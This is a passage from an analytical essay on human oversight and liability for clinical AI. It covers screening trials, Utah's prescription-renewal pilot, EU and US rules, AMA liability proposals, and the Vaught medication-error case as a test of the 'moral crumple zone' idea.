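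Better documented decisions also don't necessarily make patients healthier. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji, a physician at UCSF, describes a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which an AI tool improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. This result counts against exaggerated claims for AI, with or without a doctor, but it doesn't show that a doctor's approval makes the AI safer.

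The evidence supports Emanuel and his co-authors on one important point, that adding a doctor to a good system doesn't automatically improve it. It doesn't yet show that patients do better when AI works alone. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to AI with or without a human reviewer and compare their outcomes.

### Breast screening with fewer readings

The Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI tested a compromise. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, with the software's marks to help them. The software therefore determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but at least one always did, and radiologists still decided whom to call back.

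The trial had already found more cancers with less reading by radiologists, but those results couldn't show how many cancers the radiologists and the AI had both missed. The researchers therefore followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. They published the results in The Lancet in January 2026.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
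|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who got a clear result | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Chance could explain the difference of 11 interval cancers. But the trial had set out to show that AI wouldn't increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and the data were compatible with an increase of at most about 18%. Removing the second reader from most scans therefore seems safe when this software does the sorting.

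The benefit of finding more cancers is less certain. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the other extra cancers might have grown until the next screening found them, when treatment could have been harder. Some might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Finding cancers that would never cause harm also raises the share found at screening, so the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% may overstate the improvement.

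MASAI supports dividing radiologists' time according to risk, and it is strong evidence because it followed patients long enough to count the missed cancers. It doesn't show what would happen if nobody read the low-risk scans.

### Eye screening without a doctor

Since 2018, when the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), software has screened for diabetic eye disease without a doctor having to interpret the images. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness, often without early symptoms. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises screening again in a year.

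The FDA based its decision on a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Among patients whose photographs the software could analyse, it detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people with diabetes and 100 of them have this level of disease. The software would refer 87 of them, along with about 84 people who don't have it. A specialist would see 171 patients instead of 1,000 and could correct the false alarms, but nobody would review the 13 missed cases until the next screening.

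So under this system, a clinician can catch one kind of error but not the other. That may be a good trade if most patients wouldn't see a specialist anyway. In a trial published by Wolf and colleagues in 2024, 164 young people with diabetes either had the AI examination during a clinic visit or were referred to an eye doctor. Within six months, everyone offered the AI examination had completed it, while 22% of the others had completed an eye examination. This is some of the best support for Price's argument, although the study was small and measured completed examinations, not saved sight.

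A specialist could also read the photographs remotely, which would keep a human reviewer without making the patient travel. That works if enough specialists are available and the result comes back soon. But patients would lose some of the benefit of getting their result before they leave, while a nurse can still arrange the next appointment.

The task suits automation unusually well because the question is narrow, the photograph is standard, and doubtful cases can safely be referred. *Beyond autonomy* (2026) mentions ChestLink, a comparable system for chest X-rays with a sensitivity of 99.9%, but still argues that medicine needs AI as a teammate. Success at sorting images doesn't show that software can decide how to treat someone with several diseases.

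### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing Doctronic's software on a less clear-cut task, renewing existing prescriptions. The software doesn't choose new treatments. At the start of the pilot, the state limited it to about 190 common medicines and excluded painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for the software's decisions.

The AMA objected at the launch that AI without physicians' input poses serious risks to patients. Daniel Aaron has a more specific concern, about side effects that the software never asks about. A supporter could reply that patients who can't get an appointment may run out of medicine, and that untreated high blood pressure is dangerous too.

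Physicians wanted more information for about one in 11 of the renewals the software recommended. In phase one, they can get it before the prescription goes out, but in phase two, the patient may already have the medicine when the physician asks for a kidney test. Often this will do no harm, because the patient has been taking the same drug for months. However, the pilot hasn't yet tested whether review after the prescription goes out is good enough, because physicians have approved every renewal in advance.

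To answer that, Utah would need to know how many renewals led to harm and how many patients went without medicine under the ordinary system. Agreement with physicians is only a substitute for those figures. Owens reports a broader worry that autonomous care may spread before regulators have decided who is liable or how to pay for it.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats much medical AI as high-risk. Its Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system, and must also stay aware of automation bias. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts.

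Article 14 doesn't generally require a clinician to approve every output. A radiologist who supervises screening software and can suspend it might satisfy it as well as one who signs each report. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) explains that Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

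Under the original Act, these duties begin in August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028. Neither date has arrived, so hospitals and developers don't yet have to meet Article 14 for those products.

Since 2016, US law has exempted some decision support software from the FDA's rules for medical devices. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. One condition for the exemption is that a clinician can independently review the basis of each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. Under guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions.

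Under this test, software must give clinicians the means to review its advice, such as a description of the evidence and patient data behind it, but no one has to carry out the review. A busy clinician may never read the explanation, and experiments have found that explanations do little to help people notice bad advice. Patients can then lose both the FDA's review of the software before sale and the clinician's review of its reasoning afterwards.

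Hospitals don't always wait for FDA clearance before using a model. Cognizant notes that Epic's first sepsis model, which did poorly in Michigan, went into use as decision support without that clearance. Doctors could see a patient's score but couldn't work out whether it was right, because Epic had kept the details of the model private.

### Who answers for a missed error?

A patient who sues over a missed error can usually blame the clinician for failing to act as a reasonable colleague would have. It is harder to work out what the hospital or developer owes. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* cites a 2025 WHO survey that found only four countries in its European region had standards for who is responsible when an AI system makes an error.

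Contracts can shift more of the risk to the clinician. In *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor*, Silvertooth (2026) describes clicking "I agree" on a software update for her practice. She now considers such terms the most honest account of where liability falls. Some contracts include an indemnification clause, in which the customer promises to cover the developer's legal costs if someone sues.

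The AMA set out its alternative in an October 2026 issue brief. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the brief gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct duties, and argues that physicians can't be expected to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the system is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) adds that the brief targets developers' indemnification clauses. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* summarises a separate AMA framework from the same month, which ties accountability to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

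This principle gives sensible results in the medical examples so far. A doctor who ignores a patient's obvious distress because a screen looks normal has the evidence and the power to act. A doctor who relies on a summary that leaves out one note among hundreds may have neither, and the developer is better placed to find and fix the fault. A hospital that gives the doctor two minutes per summary controls how much time the doctor has. However, the principle is not binding law, and the AMA wrote it on behalf of doctors, one of the three parties.

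NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA decided in November 2026 to campaign for laws that protect physicians who decline to follow an AI recommendation. It also wants the developer, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective product harms a patient.

Protecting doctors from liability when they reject advice would help the endocrinologist in Toro-Tobon's example, who risks a lawsuit for trusting their own judgement about a harmless cyst. But if doctors could still be liable for following wrong advice, and never for rejecting correct advice, their safest course would be to reject any doubtful advice. If the system were very accurate, those rejections could harm more patients than they saved. It would be fairer to judge whether the doctor's decision to follow or reject the advice was reasonable given the evidence they had.

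Some responsibility is already moving to organisations. *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (Pitts and Hennessy, 2026) says that new California laws will make hospitals and clinics accountable for how AI behaves at the bedside. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) suggests that doctors could cite voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, to argue in court that the duty lay with their hospital. That would put hospitals that can't afford to follow the guidance in a difficult position.

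For systems that work alone, the developer is the obvious party to hold liable. The AMA recommends this, and Digital Diagnostics, which makes LumineticsCore, welcomes the recommendation. A developer that has to pay for its product's mistakes also has a reason to look for them, which it may lack if a clinician's signature makes someone else liable.

### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer without real control can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the crew of Air France flight 447, whose plane crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left them to fly in confusing conditions.

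American doctors seem to recognise the danger. In a survey by the AMA (2026), 81% of physicians said they used AI in their work, and clear liability rules ranked highest among the regulatory steps that would increase their trust in it. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes a "no-win" situation in which doctors have to rely on tools whose workings they can't see and are still fully accountable for the outcome.

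The best-known American prosecution of a nurse for a medication error is a useful test of Elish's idea, although it didn't involve AI. In December 2017 a doctor at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville ordered the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, typed "VE" into an electronic drug cabinet, but Versed didn't come up because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She used an override that opened a larger list of drugs, typed "VE" again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. Murphey stopped breathing and died the next day.

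Vaught had several chances to notice that she had the wrong drug. The cabinet displayed warnings, and the vial's cap was labelled as containing a paralysing agent. She also had to mix the vecuronium from powder, whereas Versed comes as a liquid. After the injection, she left Murphey unmonitored. In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge later sentenced her to three years' probation.

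The hospital had created some of the conditions for the error. Vaught said nurses used overrides every day, partly because a new records system had caused problems with the cabinets. A hospital pharmacy official testified that the problems had ended weeks earlier. The scanning area had no barcode reader, which could have shown that the drug didn't match the order. A state investigator testified that Vanderbilt bore a heavy burden of responsibility, but prosecutors charged only Vaught.

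The case only partly fits Elish's description. People in a moral crumple zone have little control, but Vaught could have read the vial. The cabinet's restriction was also correct, whereas the usual worry about AI is that a clinician will approve something wrong. However, her colleagues routinely overrode the cabinet, which made its restriction much weaker than it looked, and the only person facing prison was the last to handle the drug.

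Many reviewers of AI have less information to help them catch an error than Vaught did. A doctor who signs an AI-written discharge summary can't detect a missing diagnosis just by reading it, whereas a nurse can detect the wrong drug by reading the label. Punishing that doctor would do little to prevent the next omission and might make errors harder to find. Vaught had reported her own mistake, and the American Nurses Association warned after the verdict that criminal prosecution could discourage others from doing the same.
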